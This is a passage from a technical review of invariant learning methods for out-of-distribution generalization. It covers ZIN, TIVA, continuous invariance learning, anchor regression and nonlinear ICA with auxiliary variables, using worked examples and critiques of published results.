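Suppose a finding appears in 50% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy patients at every hospital. Its likelihood ratio is 50%/10% = 5, so by Bayes' rule, seeing the finding multiplies the odds of disease by 5. At a hospital with 30% prevalence, the odds rise from 3/7 to 15/7, so about 68% of patients with the finding have the disease. At a hospital with 1% prevalence, the odds rise from 1/99 to 5/99, so about 5% of patients with the finding have it.

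So the finding fails the preserving condition, even though it is the feature a radiologist would want the model to use and it reflects the disease in the same way everywhere. In the diagram hospital → disease → finding, conditioning on the finding does not block the path from hospital to disease.

The consequences can be worse than a lost feature, because ZIN's objective can also favor a spurious one. With equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, a model that uses only the finding has a loss of 0.53 bits and a gap of 0.12 bits. If each image also carries the hospital's logo, a model that uses both the finding and the logo has a loss of 0.41 bits. Its gap is zero, because knowing the hospital adds nothing to the logo. The model that uses the logo therefore scores better on both terms of ZIN's objective, at any penalty weight. The logo is a spurious feature that fails the distinguishing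 condition because it determines $Z$.

### Two remedies for prevalence

One remedy is to equalize prevalence by reweighting. If $q(y)$ is a common target prevalence and $P(y \mid z)$ the actual one at hospital $z$, each example receives the weight

$$\frac{q(y)}{P(y \mid z)}.$$

With a target of 30%, each diseased patient at the 1% hospital counts 30 times and each healthy patient 0.71 times. The probability of disease given the finding is then 68% at both hospitals, and the logo no longer improves the prediction.

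Reweighting works on the assumption that only the prevalence differs, so that the finding is equally common among diseased patients everywhere. The assumption fails if one hospital receives more advanced cases, in which the finding is easier to see. Reweighting also adds noise, because 100 of the 10,000 patients at the 1% hospital would supply 30% of the total weight. The trained model's probabilities refer to the chosen prevalence, so a hospital must convert them to its own prevalence before using them.

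Reweighting is harmful when the feature causes the label. In the example where $Z$ changed only how common $X_1$ was, 40% of labels were 1 in the first environment and 60% in the second. Reweighting both to 50% changes the probability of label 1 given $X_1 = 1$ from 75% in both environments to 82% in the first and 67% in the second, so $X_1$ no longer satisfies the preserving condition.

The other remedy replaces the invariance condition with

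$$\Phi(X) \perp Z \mid Y,$$

which requires the learned features to have the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same label. The finding satisfies this at any prevalence, and the logo does not. The assumption is again that the label causes the useful features and that the environment does not alter their appearance given the label. In the example just used, $X_1 = 1$ among examples with label 1 in 56% of cases in the first environment and 88% in the second, so the constraint would penalize the invariant feature.

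Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence constraint suits every data set. They consider recorded attributes that affect the input but not the label. If the label causes the attribute, or selection links the two, the features that cause the label are independent of the attribute given the label. If the label and the attribute share a hidden cause, the constraint must not condition on the label, because the label is a collider between the useful features and the hidden cause. When the environment is also correlated with the causes of the label, for instance because more women visit one hospital, the constraint is correct only if it also conditions on the environment.

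Their method, CACM, applies the constraint that matches each attribute's relation to the label. They tested it on digits whose colour, rotation or both changed between training and test environments. CACM reached 70.4% accuracy when colour changed, 62.4% when rotation changed and 54.1% when both changed, compared with 50.0%, 61.2% and 39.6% for IRM. CACM had an advantage because it was given a record of each attribute and a person's judgement of how it relates to the label. The mixed results still agree with a warning in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) that a method suited to one causal structure may not work well on another.

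### Common kinds of metadata

Whether a type of metadata is admissible depends on the case. For each of seven common types, the table gives an example in which the variable could work and what would make it fail.

| Metadata | Could work if | Would break if |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Equipment or lighting changes over the years | The label becomes more common for reasons outside the invariant features, as in an epidemic |
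| Coordinates | The background of an object varies from place to place | Location affects the label directly, as when local law determines land use |
| Device | A clinic assigns patients to scanners regardless of their condition | Sicker patients go to one scanner, or the scanners serve hospitals with different prevalence |
| Batch | A laboratory assigns samples to batches at random | It processes diseased and healthy samples in separate batches |
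| User | Users differ in their cameras or writing styles | Users choose the label themselves, and some give higher ratings than others |
| Annotator | Annotators also took the photographs and share one standard of labelling | Their standards differ |
| Demographic attribute | It changes how the input looks but not the label given the invariant features | It changes the risk of disease in ways the image does not show, or annotators label the groups differently |

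Annotators who only supply labels, and who receive their images at random, can influence only the label. If their standards differ, the preserving condition fails, and if their standards agree, the annotator's name is uninformative. User numbers can also amount to an index of the examples if most users contribute only one.

Kaur and colleagues treat hospitals' methods of staining slides and acquiring images as independent of the label, but cite evidence that toxicity labels for online comments are correlated with demographic groups. Independence is a reasonable assumption for the staining method itself, but a hospital's name also carries information about how common the disease is among its patients, so it may not be independent of the label.

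Two experiments by Lin and colleagues show how difficult it can be to judge whether metadata meet the conditions. In one, on land cover, climate variables gave a weaker result than latitude and longitude, which they attribute to the information that climate contains about the label. But average climate is nearly a function of location, so a flexible enough partition function could produce the same environments from the coordinates. If climate breaks the preserving condition, location should too. In another experiment, on predicting whether a face is smiling, one of the seven auxiliary attributes is "high cheekbones". Smiling lifts the cheeks, so this attribute is plausibly an effect of the label.

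Their house-price experiment uses a version of the prevalence remedy. The auxiliary variable is the year of construction, and they first normalize the prices of houses built in the same year. Tan and colleagues, who reuse the data, explain this as a correction for the natural rise in value over the years. This normalization has the same weakness as reweighting. If newer houses cost more because they are larger, and size is an invariant feature, normalizing within years makes the relation between size and price differ from year to year.

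### What the data can and cannot show

An ordinary statistical test can check whether $Z$ is independent of the label. If it is not, establishing how the two are related is harder. Kaur and colleagues give tests that distinguish between selection, an effect of the label and a hidden common cause. These tests require that all attributes be observed, that those correlated with the label be of one type, and that the environment be independent of the label's causes. Kaur and colleagues conclude that without the last requirement, observed data cannot distinguish the three, so a person has to decide which applies.

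*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* proposes another check. It trains an ordinary model, measures how much information the environment carries about the true labels, and subtracts how much it carries about the model's predictions. A remainder near zero indicates that the inputs account for the association between environment and label. But the inputs include the spurious features, so a model that uses the hospital's logo can reproduce the difference in prevalence and leave almost no remainder, even though the finding alone fails the preserving condition.

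Shuffling an auxiliary variable across examples tests whether a method uses the information in it. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) reports a house-price experiment in which shuffling the auxiliary inputs raised the squared error of its own method from 0.4078 to 0.5120 and that of a competing method, TV-IRM, from 0.4821 to 0.7010. These increases indicate that both methods were using real information in the inputs. They are not evidence for the preserving condition, because a variable that affects the label directly also contains real information.

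Researchers can measure the distinguishing condition only when they know a spurious feature, as in a simulation. Tan and colleagues tried this with a binary label and reported gaps between 0.57 and 1.31. A binary label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so the largest gaps cannot be differences in entropy. The estimates also grew as the two training environments became more alike, when the true gap should shrink. They come from neural networks' losses on test data, which confident errors can inflate. These problems make the estimates poor evidence that the condition holds.

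### TIVA: partitioning on attributes independent of the label

TIVA, the method of Tan and colleagues, is based on the independence test and does not need a human to choose $Z$. It searches the inputs $X$ for information $u(X)$ that is independent of the label, computes a partition from $u(X)$, and then trains with the same kind of penalty as ZIN.

The search has two versions. TIVA-s, for tables of numbers, fits a gate between 0 and 1 to each column according to how much the column helps predict the label. It then reverses the gates, so that the unhelpful columns define the environments. TIVA-f, for images and other complex inputs, trains one network to extract $u(X)$ while training a second to predict the label from it. A third network encodes the information relevant to the label, and a fourth must reconstruct the input from this encoding and $u(X)$, which prevents $u(X)$ from becoming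 empty.

The guarantee assumes faithfulness and an input attribute that is independent of the label and can expose every spurious feature. Tan and colleagues tested the method on the three data sets just mentioned and on a simulation in which the spurious correlation changes over time. In the table, worst accuracy is the lowest accuracy across the test environments.

| Task and measure | ERM | ZIN | TIVA-s | TIVA-f |
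|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, environments far apart: worst accuracy | 57.3% | 85.4% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Simulation, environments close together: worst accuracy | 7.6% | 64.7% | 34.8% | 34.3% |
| Smiling faces: worst accuracy | 47.6% | 67.3% | 45.7% | 60.3% |
| House prices: mean squared error | 0.476 | 0.334 | 0.328 | 0.305 |
| Land cover: accuracy in Africa, absent from training | 58.3% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 68.3% |

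TIVA improved on ERM in most cases, but ZIN with chosen metadata did better in the simulation and on the face task. In the simulation and the land-cover task, the "no domain information" comparison still included time and location among TIVA's inputs, so TIVA had access to the metadata but had to pick them out itself. When Tan and colleagues replaced time with random noise, the worst accuracy in the first simulation fell to 55.0%, about the level of ERM.

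A more basic difficulty is that the proof treats $u(X)$ as a variable in the causal diagram. This is reasonable if $u$ selects whole columns, but a network that computes new functions of the inputs can also produce combinations that are independent of the label only because two influences cancel. The faithfulness assumption rules out such cancellations.

The binary example contains such a function. Let $D$ record whether $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ. From the pooled percentages, they differ 32.5% of the time for each label, so $D$ is independent of the label. But among examples with $X_1 = 1$, the label is 1 94% of the time when the features agree and 35% of the time when they differ, so the preserving condition fails. Splitting the data by $D$ would give the invariant feature $X_1$ a gap of 0.30 bits and the spurious feature $X_2$ a gap of 0.10 bits. Because the two features together determine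 $D$, they would have no gap when used together, and the model would keep both, as in ordinary training.

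## Theory: time and location as continuous indices

A timestamp can meet both of ZIN's conditions and still be awkward to use, because almost every example has a different one. Time, latitude and longitude are continuous indices, whose values vary smoothly and have a meaningful distance between them. Most invariant learning objectives compare a few separate environments with many examples in each. A user can treat every timestamp as a separate environment, divide the timeline into bins, or use an objective that treats the index as a number.

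### One environment per timestamp

If each example is its own environment, REx penalizes the variance of the loss across single examples. Shuffling the timestamps would not change this penalty, so the method does not use time.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Invariance Learning*, whose first author also led the work on ZIN, analysed how REx approaches this state as the number of environments grows. They divide $n$ examples equally among $T$ environments and compare a model that uses only the invariant feature with one that uses only the spurious feature. They assume that:

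- the invariant model has the same expected loss in every environment, while the spurious model's expected loss varies between environments, following a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_R^2$;
- the loss on a single example differs from the expected loss of its environment by normal noise, with variance $\sigma_v^2$ for the invariant model and $\sigma_s^2$ for the spurious one;
- the noise levels $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_s$ are independent draws from the same exponential distribution.

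Their proposition has two parts. If $n/T$ grows without limit, the expected REx objective is lower for the invariant model with probability approaching 1. But if

$$T \geq \frac{\sigma_R \sqrt{n}}{\Delta\, G^{-1}(1/4)},$$

it is lower for the spurious model with probability at least 1/4. The term $G^{-1}(1/4)$ seems to mean the value that $\sigma_v - \sigma_s$ exceeds with probability 1/4, and the paper does not define $\Delta$.

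The average loss in one environment is computed from $n/T$ examples, so its noise has variance $T\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the model's noise variance. Summed over $T$ environments, this noise adds $T^2\sigma^2/n$ to the penalty, while the real differences between environments add $T\sigma_R^2$, so the noise dominates when there are enough environments.

However, the threshold of $\sqrt{n}$ does not follow. The two terms are equal at $T = n\sigma_R^2/\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $n$. The full proof gets $\sqrt{n}$ by using $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ where the variance should be $\sigma^2/n$. The two parts of the proposition also contradict each other. If $T$ is a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{n}$, the second part implies failure at least a quarter of the time. But the number of examples per environment still grows without limit, so the first part implies success.

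Noise raises the penalty of both models, so it reverses their order only if the invariant model is noisier. If we ignore the difference in average loss, the corrected condition for this reversal is that each environment has fewer than $(\sigma_v^2 - \sigma_s^2)/\sigma_R^2$ examples.

The table below shows the expected variance of the loss across environments as the 50,000 training examples of Colored MNIST are split into more and smaller environments. The loss is the error rate, and the values are calculated from the data set's known percentages.

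| Environments | Examples in each | Variance, colour only | Variance, shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0000 |
| 224 (about √n) | 223 | 0.0031 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.0050 | 0.0038 |
| 2,000 | 25 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.1275 | 0.1875 |

Little has changed at 224 environments. At 1,000, shape still has the smaller variance, but the difference has halved, so the penalty weight must double to offset colour's lower average error. At 2,000 or more, no penalty weight can offset it.

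Lin, Zhou and colleagues ran this experiment with up to 1,024 environments. The test accuracy of REx and IRMv1 fell as the number of environments rose, reaching 51.7% and 50.4% at 1,024 environments of about 49 examples each. Seven other invariance methods scored between 47.2% and 58.3%, and the paper's proposed method, CIL, scored 67.2%.

A classifier that used only colour would score 10% on the test data, so reliance on colour does not explain an accuracy near 50%. The model may have ignored both features. A model that assigns both classes a probability of 50% has the same loss on every example and no gradient with respect to rescaling, so it incurs no penalty under REx or IRMv1, however noisy the environments are. In a related test with gradual drift, IRMv1 was right only about half the time even on its training data. But this happened with two bins as well as with 1,000, so a large number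 of environments cannot be the only cause. REx kept a training accuracy of 79% in the same test with 1,000 environments, so it had not ignored both features.

### The cost of binning

In the 1,024-environment experiment, the reliability of colour changes only once, halfway along the index. A single cut there would restore the two original environments, but in practice the user does not know where to cut.

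Suppose the user cuts the timeline into two equal bins, and colour's reliability rises from 80% to 90%. If it rises at the midpoint, the bins have reliabilities of 80% and 90%. If it rises a quarter of the way through, they have 85% and 90%, and a penalty on the variance of the loss is a quarter of what it was with the midpoint rise. If colour is instead 90% reliable in the first and last quarters and 80% reliable in between, both bins have 85% and the penalty is zero.

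Finer bins solve this but add noise. If reliability drifts at a steady rate, $K$ equal bins preserve a fraction $1 - 1/K^2$ of its variance over time, which is 75% for two bins, 94% for four and 98% for eight. The noise in the penalty grows in proportion to $K$, so using more than a few bins gains little. This does not apply to a pattern that repeats every week, because monthly bins average nearly all of it away.

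Lin, Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on simulated data with 2,000 examples, in which the reliability of the spurious features follows either a straight line or a sine wave. The table gives test accuracy.

| Bins | IRMv1, line | REx, line | IRMv1, sine | REx, sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.1% | 39.7% | 66.2% | 59.8% |
| 4 | 55.4% | 55.8% | 69.9% | 64.1% |
| 8 | 47.9% | 46.5% | 59.0% | 68.2% |
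| 16 | 30.7% | 44.1% | 56.9% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 25.9% | 41.9% | 41.3% | 63.3% |

ERM scored 25.3% and 36.2%, so with 100 bins IRMv1 had lost nearly all of its advantage over ERM. CIL scored 61.0% and 76.3% without bins. The figures are averages of three runs, some of which differ by more than ten points, so the exact optimal number of bins is uncertain. The paper's main comparison also understates REx's best result on the straight line, listing it as 46.5% when the appendix reports 55.8% with four bins.

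The best number of bins also depends on the data set. The accuracy of IRMv1 fell from 71.5% with two bins to 52.1% with 50 when the index was the age of insurance customers, but rose from 72.7% to 75.4% when the index was the year a house was built. On the simulated data, the main comparison reports the most successful split for each method, which a user could not identify without data from the future. ZIN learns the cuts from the data, but the user must still choose how many environments to allow.

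### Continuous invariance learning

With the index $t$ in place of $E$, the invariance condition becomes $Y \perp t \mid \Phi(X)$. The condition is symmetric in $Y$ and $t$, so if the time does not improve a prediction of the label from the representation, the label does not improve a prediction of the time from it. REx and IRM use the first form of the condition, and CIL uses the second.

CIL trains two regressors alongside the model. The first, $h$, predicts $t$ from the representation $\Phi(x)$. The second, $g$, predicts $t$ from the representation and the label. If the label helps, $g$ has the smaller error, and the difference between the two squared errors is the penalty:

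$$\min_{w, \Phi, h} \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(w(\Phi(x)), y\big) + \lambda\Big(\big(h(\Phi(x)) - t\big)^2 - \big(g(\Phi(x), y) - t\big)^2\Big)\Big].$$

Maximizing over $g$ and minimizing over $h$ make each regressor's error as small as possible. The representation then has to change until the label no longer improves the prediction of time.

CIL pools examples by class, so in the 1,024-environment experiment it estimates the average time for each label from about 25,000 examples, whereas REx and IRM in effect estimate the average label at each time from about 49. Squared error also accounts for distance in time, so predicting Tuesday instead of Monday is penalized less than predicting the wrong year. Separate bins treat neighbouring months as no more alike than months ten years apart.

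The penalty is in squared units of $t$, so switching from years to days multiplies it by about 133,000. A value of $\lambda$ therefore means little unless the user also states the scale of the index.

CIL is better implemented from its objective than from the printed algorithm. The algorithm updates $g$ to increase its own squared error, which would make it a worse predictor. It also omits the error of $g$ from the update of the representation, so training would favor representations that encode the time. These are probably mistakes in the write-up, since the reported results would be hard to explain otherwise.

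The paper also bounds how far the trained model can fall short of the best value of the objective. The sampling error in the bound shrinks roughly as $1/n$, and the number of distinct times does not appear in it. But the proof assumes that the objective is strongly convex in the model's parameters and strongly concave in those of $g$, an assumption that deep networks do not generally satisfy.

### Equal means are not independence

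CIL's main theorem assumes that $h$ and $g$ are flexible enough to represent the averages they are supposed to predict. The penalty is then zero if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid \Phi(X)] = \mathbb{E}[t \mid \Phi(X), Y]$$

for every label. With optimal regressors, the penalty is the mean squared distance between these two quantities. Full independence would require the whole distribution of $t$ to be the same for every label, and not just its mean.

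In an appendix, Lin, Zhou and colleagues describe both CIL and the older methods as matching first moments (means). The older methods lose nothing by this when the label is a class, but two very different distributions of a continuous $t$ can have the same mean. CIL thus reduces the noise but weakens the condition it checks.

A simple case, which is a derivation from the theorem and not a result in the paper, shows how this can fail. Let $t$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let the two labels be equally common at all times, and let colour match the label with probability $p(t)$, whose average is $\bar{p}$. Among digits of one colour, the times at which colour and label match have a density proportional to $p(t)$, and the times at which they disagree have a density proportional to $1 - p(t)$. With $c = \mathrm{Cov}(t, p(t))$, the mean times are

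$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{\bar{p}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{2} - \frac{c}{1 - \bar{p}},$$

and the penalty on a representation that keeps only colour is

$$\frac{c^2}{\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p})}.$$

The penalty is nonzero only if reliability covaries with time. If reliability rises from 80% to 90% at the midpoint, the mean times are 0.515 and 0.417, and the penalty is about 0.0012, or 1.5% of the variance of $t$. This is small, but a large $\lambda$ can make it affect training. If colour is instead 90% reliable in the first and last quarters and 80% in between, $c$ is zero and both means equal one half, so the penalty is zero at any $\lambda$, even with unlimited data. Adding the shape of the digit does not change this, so the model keeps both features, as in ordinary training. The same holds for any drift that is symmetric about the midpoint.

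Seasons can produce this pattern. Suppose snow in the background of camera-trap images predicts the species most reliably in January and least reliably in July. If $t$ is the day of the year counted from 1 January, the pattern is nearly symmetric and CIL barely penalizes it. If $t$ is counted from 1 April, CIL clearly penalizes the same pattern in the same images. Location has a similar problem. If a background cue is more reliable around the whole coast of a round island than inland, the difference leaves the average position unchanged.

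### Matching more than the mean

An older method for a related task has the same weakness. *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation* (Wang, He and Katabi, 2020) covers the case where unlabelled data from the target environments, such as records of patients in a different age range, are available during training. Its method, CIDA, trains an encoder to produce output that carries no information about the index, while a second network, the discriminator, tries to predict the index from that output. Wang, He and Katabi prove that, with squared error, the encoder reaches its optimum exactly when the mean of the index is the same for every encoding. They note the risk that only the means match and propose a fix, although they report that CIDA often worked well in their experiments.

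In their improved version, PCIDA, the discriminator predicts a normal distribution instead of a single value, and a poor fit of either the mean or the variance lowers its likelihood. At the optimum, the index has the same mean and variance given any encoding. They suggest using more complex distributions, such as mixtures, to match further moments. Both versions align the encodings without using the label, so they have the same problem as CORAL when prevalence changes with the index.

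The idea carries over to CIL, though this is an inference and has not been tested. In the symmetric example, the variance of $t$ is 0.087 where colour and label match and 0.0625 where they disagree, so regressors that predicted the variance as well as the mean would detect colour. It would be simpler to have $h$ and $g$ predict several functions of time, such as $t$ and $t^2$, or the sine and cosine of the date. Lin, Zhou and colleagues state that their results hold when $t$ is a vector, and independence means equal means for every function of $t$. Sine and cosine also remove the false jump between 31 December and 1 January.

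If $h$ and $g$ predicted the full distribution of $t$ and the penalty compared their log-likelihoods, its ideal value would be the information that the label and the time share given the representation. This equals $H(Y \mid \Phi) - H(Y \mid \Phi, t)$, the gap in ZIN's objective with time as the environment. The condition would then be complete, but more flexible regressors can also fit noise more easily.

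### Anchor regression

Statisticians had already developed a method that accepts continuous variables directly. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from a linear model that predicts $Y$ from $X$ with coefficients $b$ and leaves a residual $Y - X^\top b$. An anchor $A$ is a recorded variable that makes the data vary but that no other variable in the model influences, such as the date or the experimental batch. Let $P_A$ be the operation that replaces a variable with its best linear prediction from $A$. Anchor regression splits the residual into a part that the anchor predicts and a part that it does not, and weights the first by $\gamma$:

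$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big].$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the two parts have equal weight and the method is ordinary least squares. With $\gamma = 0$, it removes the anchor's linear effect from both $X$ and $Y$ before fitting. As $\gamma$ tends to infinity, it approaches instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects from variation originating outside the system.

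The guarantee assumes a linear causal model in which the anchor shifts the variables by $MA$, where $M$ is an unknown matrix. For any $b$, the loss above equals the highest expected squared error over all shifts $v$ that satisfy

$$v v^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\, \mathbb{E}[A A^\top]\, M^\top.$$

The new data may shift in the directions in which the anchor shifted the training data, by up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the typical shift in training, or about 2.24 times when $\gamma = 5$. The method does not protect against shifts in other directions.

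Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the choice of $\gamma$ with an anchor that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In the model, $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, so the causal coefficient of $X$ is 1. $H$ is a hidden common cause, and all the noise has variance 1. The errors in the table follow from these equations for test data in which a constant shift of $X$ replaces the anchor.

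| Method | Coefficient | Error, no shift | Error, shift of 1.8 | Error, shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor's effect removed (γ = 0) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Instrumental variables (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient is best for very large shifts, but for moderate shifts it discards useful information about $H$. Invariant learning as described so far targets the bottom row, while anchor regression lets the user choose a point in between.

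Anchor regression can also use metadata that the preserving condition rules out. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) explains that the anchor may directly influence the label and the hidden variables, provided that nothing influences the anchor. A date that affects the label through a change in policy can therefore serve as an anchor. In such cases the coefficients no longer identify causal effects, although *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) points out that the guarantee against shifts still applies. Time of day would not qualify if doctors examined the sickest patients at night, because the illness would then influence the anchor.

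How the user encodes time matters here too. If every timestamp is its own category, the anchor predicts any residual perfectly. The first term of the loss is then zero, the second is $\gamma$ times the ordinary squared error, and the method gives the least-squares solution for every positive $\gamma$. If time enters as a single number, the penalty depends only on the covariance between the residual and time, which the method estimates from all the examples. But a residual that is high in winter and low in summer may have zero covariance with the date, in which case the penalty misses it, just as CIL misses the symmetric drift. Adding $t^2$ or seasonal terms to $A$ again reduces the problem.

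For categories with several examples each, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a bound for a version of the method that gives all categories equal weight and favours models with few predictors. With $s$ relevant predictors out of $d$, and $m$ categories of which the smallest has $n_{\min}$ examples, the excess error is of the order

$$\frac{s\,(\log d + \log m)}{n_{\min}}.$$

The number of categories matters little in itself, but a category with very few examples weakens the bound. They expect a similar result for continuous anchors but do not derive one.

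They applied the method to 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The predictors were temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The anchor was the day, with about 24 examples in each category. The best $\gamma$ for the 90th percentile of the daily error was about 2, which lowered it by 10% compared with least squares. The best $\gamma$ for the 5th percentile was about 0.35, so protection on bad days reduces accuracy somewhat on good ones. Both values were the best on the held-out data, so the improvement is somewhat optimistic.

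For normally distributed data, they prove that $\gamma$ corresponds to such a percentile. For example, $\gamma = 3.84$ minimizes the 95th percentile of the expected squared error across values of the anchor. For other data, they recommend choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation that holds out whole days or batches, assuming that future variation will resemble past variation.

Anchor regression needs meaningful predictors in separate columns, so it cannot learn features from pixels as CIL can. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) extended it to boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. The researchers predicted circulatory failure, kidney injury and two laboratory values for about 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases, with anchors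 based on metadata such as the source database, the year of admission and the ward. The penalty improved predictions for databases absent from training, most for those least like the training data. It also seemed to work with anchors that other variables might influence. The guarantee against bounded shifts does not carry over to the trees, which have only a preliminary result in the limit of infinite $\gamma$. Londschien and colleagues rely instead on the analogy with the linear case and on trees predicting constant values outside the range of their training data, which keeps predictions within the range of observed values.

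## Theory: recovering hidden features with an auxiliary variable

Anchor regression and Lin and colleagues' main theorem both need features that are already separate. A photograph does not provide them, because each pixel depends on the animal, the background and the light together. Another body of theory uses an auxiliary variable to recover hidden factors from the data they jointly produce. Most of this work belongs to research on independent component analysis (ICA), and the variable is usually written $u$.

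### Why independence is not enough

ICA assumes that the observed data $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ are a mixture of latent (unobserved) variables $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ that are statistically independent. For example, several microphones in a room each pick up a different blend of the same voices. If the mixing is linear, $x = As$, and at most one of the latents is normally distributed, independence is enough to recover them up to their order and scale.

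Nonlinear ICA allows any smooth and invertible mixing, $x = f(s)$, and independence is then not enough to identify $s$. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, explain this with a 1999 result that for any two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, there is a function $g(x_1, x_2)$ that is independent of $x_1$. One such function is the percentile of $x_2$ among all cases with the same $x_1$. This percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $x_1$, so the two are independent, and together they determine $x_2$. An algorithm that required only independence could therefore return the raw pixel $x_1$ as a latent, even though it depends on both the animal and the light.

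### True pairs and shuffled pairs

Hyvärinen and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with an observed variable $u$. They assume that each latent depends on $u$, but that the latents are independent of one another once one knows $u$:

$$\log p(s \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(s_i, u).$$

The latents may still be correlated overall. In camera-trap images, snow cover and daylight both vary with the month, so they are correlated over the year, but they may be independent within a given month. Other candidates for $u$ are the position of a patch within an image, the sound that accompanies a video, and the class label.

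The method trains a classifier on two kinds of pairs. Half are true pairs $(x, u)$ from the data, and in the other half $u$ has been shuffled across examples. The classifier has to tell them apart using a score of the form

$$r(x, u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i(h_i(x), u),$$

where a neural network computes the features $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and each function $\psi_i$ combines just one feature with $u$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best score is $\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x)$, which measures how much more probable the input is given $u$ than overall.

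The restricted form of the score is what separates the latents. Write each true latent as a function of the learned features, $s_i = v_i(h)$. The best score then satisfies

$$\sum_i \psi_i(h_i, u) = \sum_i q_i(v_i(h), u) - \log p_s(v(h)),$$

where $p_s$ is the overall density of the latents. Now differentiate both sides with respect to two different features, $h_j$ and $h_k$. The left side becomes zero because no term contains both. On the right, each latent contributes two unknowns, the product $\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial h_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial h_k}$ and the mixed derivative $\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial h_j \partial h_k}$. Their coefficients are the second and first derivatives of $q_i$, which change with $u$. The last term does not involve $u$, so subtracting the equation for a reference value $u_0$ removes it.

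This leaves $2n$ unknowns, and each additional value of $u$ gives one linear equation with zero on one side. If $2n$ of these equations are linearly independent, all the unknowns must be zero. Each true latent then depends on only one learned feature.

The *assumption of variability* is the requirement that enough independent equations exist. At every point there must be $2n + 1$ values of $u$ for which the vectors

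$$w(s, u) = \left(\frac{\partial q_1}{\partial s_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial q_n}{\partial s_n}, \frac{\partial^2 q_1}{\partial s_1^2}, \dots, \frac{\partial^2 q_n}{\partial s_n^2}\right)$$

differ from the vector at $u_0$ in $2n$ linearly independent directions. Ten latents therefore require 21 values of $u$.

The theorem recovers the latents in an unknown order, each up to an unknown invertible function. The background might appear as the seventh feature, on a distorted scale, and nothing would mark it as spurious. The proof also requires the learned mapping $h$ to be invertible. Hyvärinen and colleagues did not enforce this in their simulations but still recovered the latents about as well as an earlier method.

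### Many values are not always enough

If $u$ must take $2n + 1$ distinct values to recover $n$ latents, then in the benchmark of Koh and colleagues, hospital alone (five values) could support at most two latents, laboratory batch alone (51 values) at most 25, and camera trap alone (323 values) at most 161.

Those figures are upper limits, because the values of $u$ must also affect the latents in different ways. If $u$ is time and every log-density drifts at a steady rate, $q_i(s_i, t) = a_i(s_i) + t\,b_i(s_i)$, then all the difference vectors lie along one line, and even a million timestamps supply only one independent equation. A yearly cycle made up of a sine and a cosine supplies two. Ten latents would need 20, more than a smooth trend with a seasonal cycle provides. The paper does not discuss these cases, but the limitation follows from its assumption of variability.

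Computing $u$ from the input does not solve the problem. If $u = s_1 + s_2$, for example, knowing $u$ and $s_1$ determines $s_2$, so the two latents are no longer independent given $u$. For this reason, Hyvärinen and colleagues warn against choosing a deterministic function of $x$ as $u$. So the partitions that TIVA computes from the input would not generally qualify as $u$.

### Time segments as a special case

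Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced time-contrastive learning in 2016. It cuts a time series into segments, labels each data point with the number of its segment, and trains a network to predict that number. To do this, the network has to represent how the distributions of the latents differ between segments. The later framework covers the same model by setting $u$ to the segment number, but its classifier distinguishes true pairs from shuffled ones.

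The 2016 theory assumes that each latent follows an exponential family distribution, which has the form

$$p(s_i \mid u) = \frac{Q_i(s_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(s_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\right].$$

The functions $T_{ij}$, known as sufficient statistics, are fixed. Only their weights $\lambda_{ij}$ and $Z_i$ change with $u$, where $Z_i$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a normal distribution with mean zero and a changing variance, $k = 1$ and the statistic is $s_i^2$. If the mean changes too, $k = 2$ and the statistics are $s_i$ and $s_i^2$.

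The assumption of variability cannot hold when $k = 1$, because each latent then provides only one direction of change and the proof requires two. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove a separate theorem for exponential families. It requires $nk + 1$ suitable values of $u$ but recovers only linear combinations of the sufficient statistics. In the changing-variance example, these are weighted sums of the squared latents. Linear ICA may be able to separate the sums, but it cannot recover the sign of each latent.

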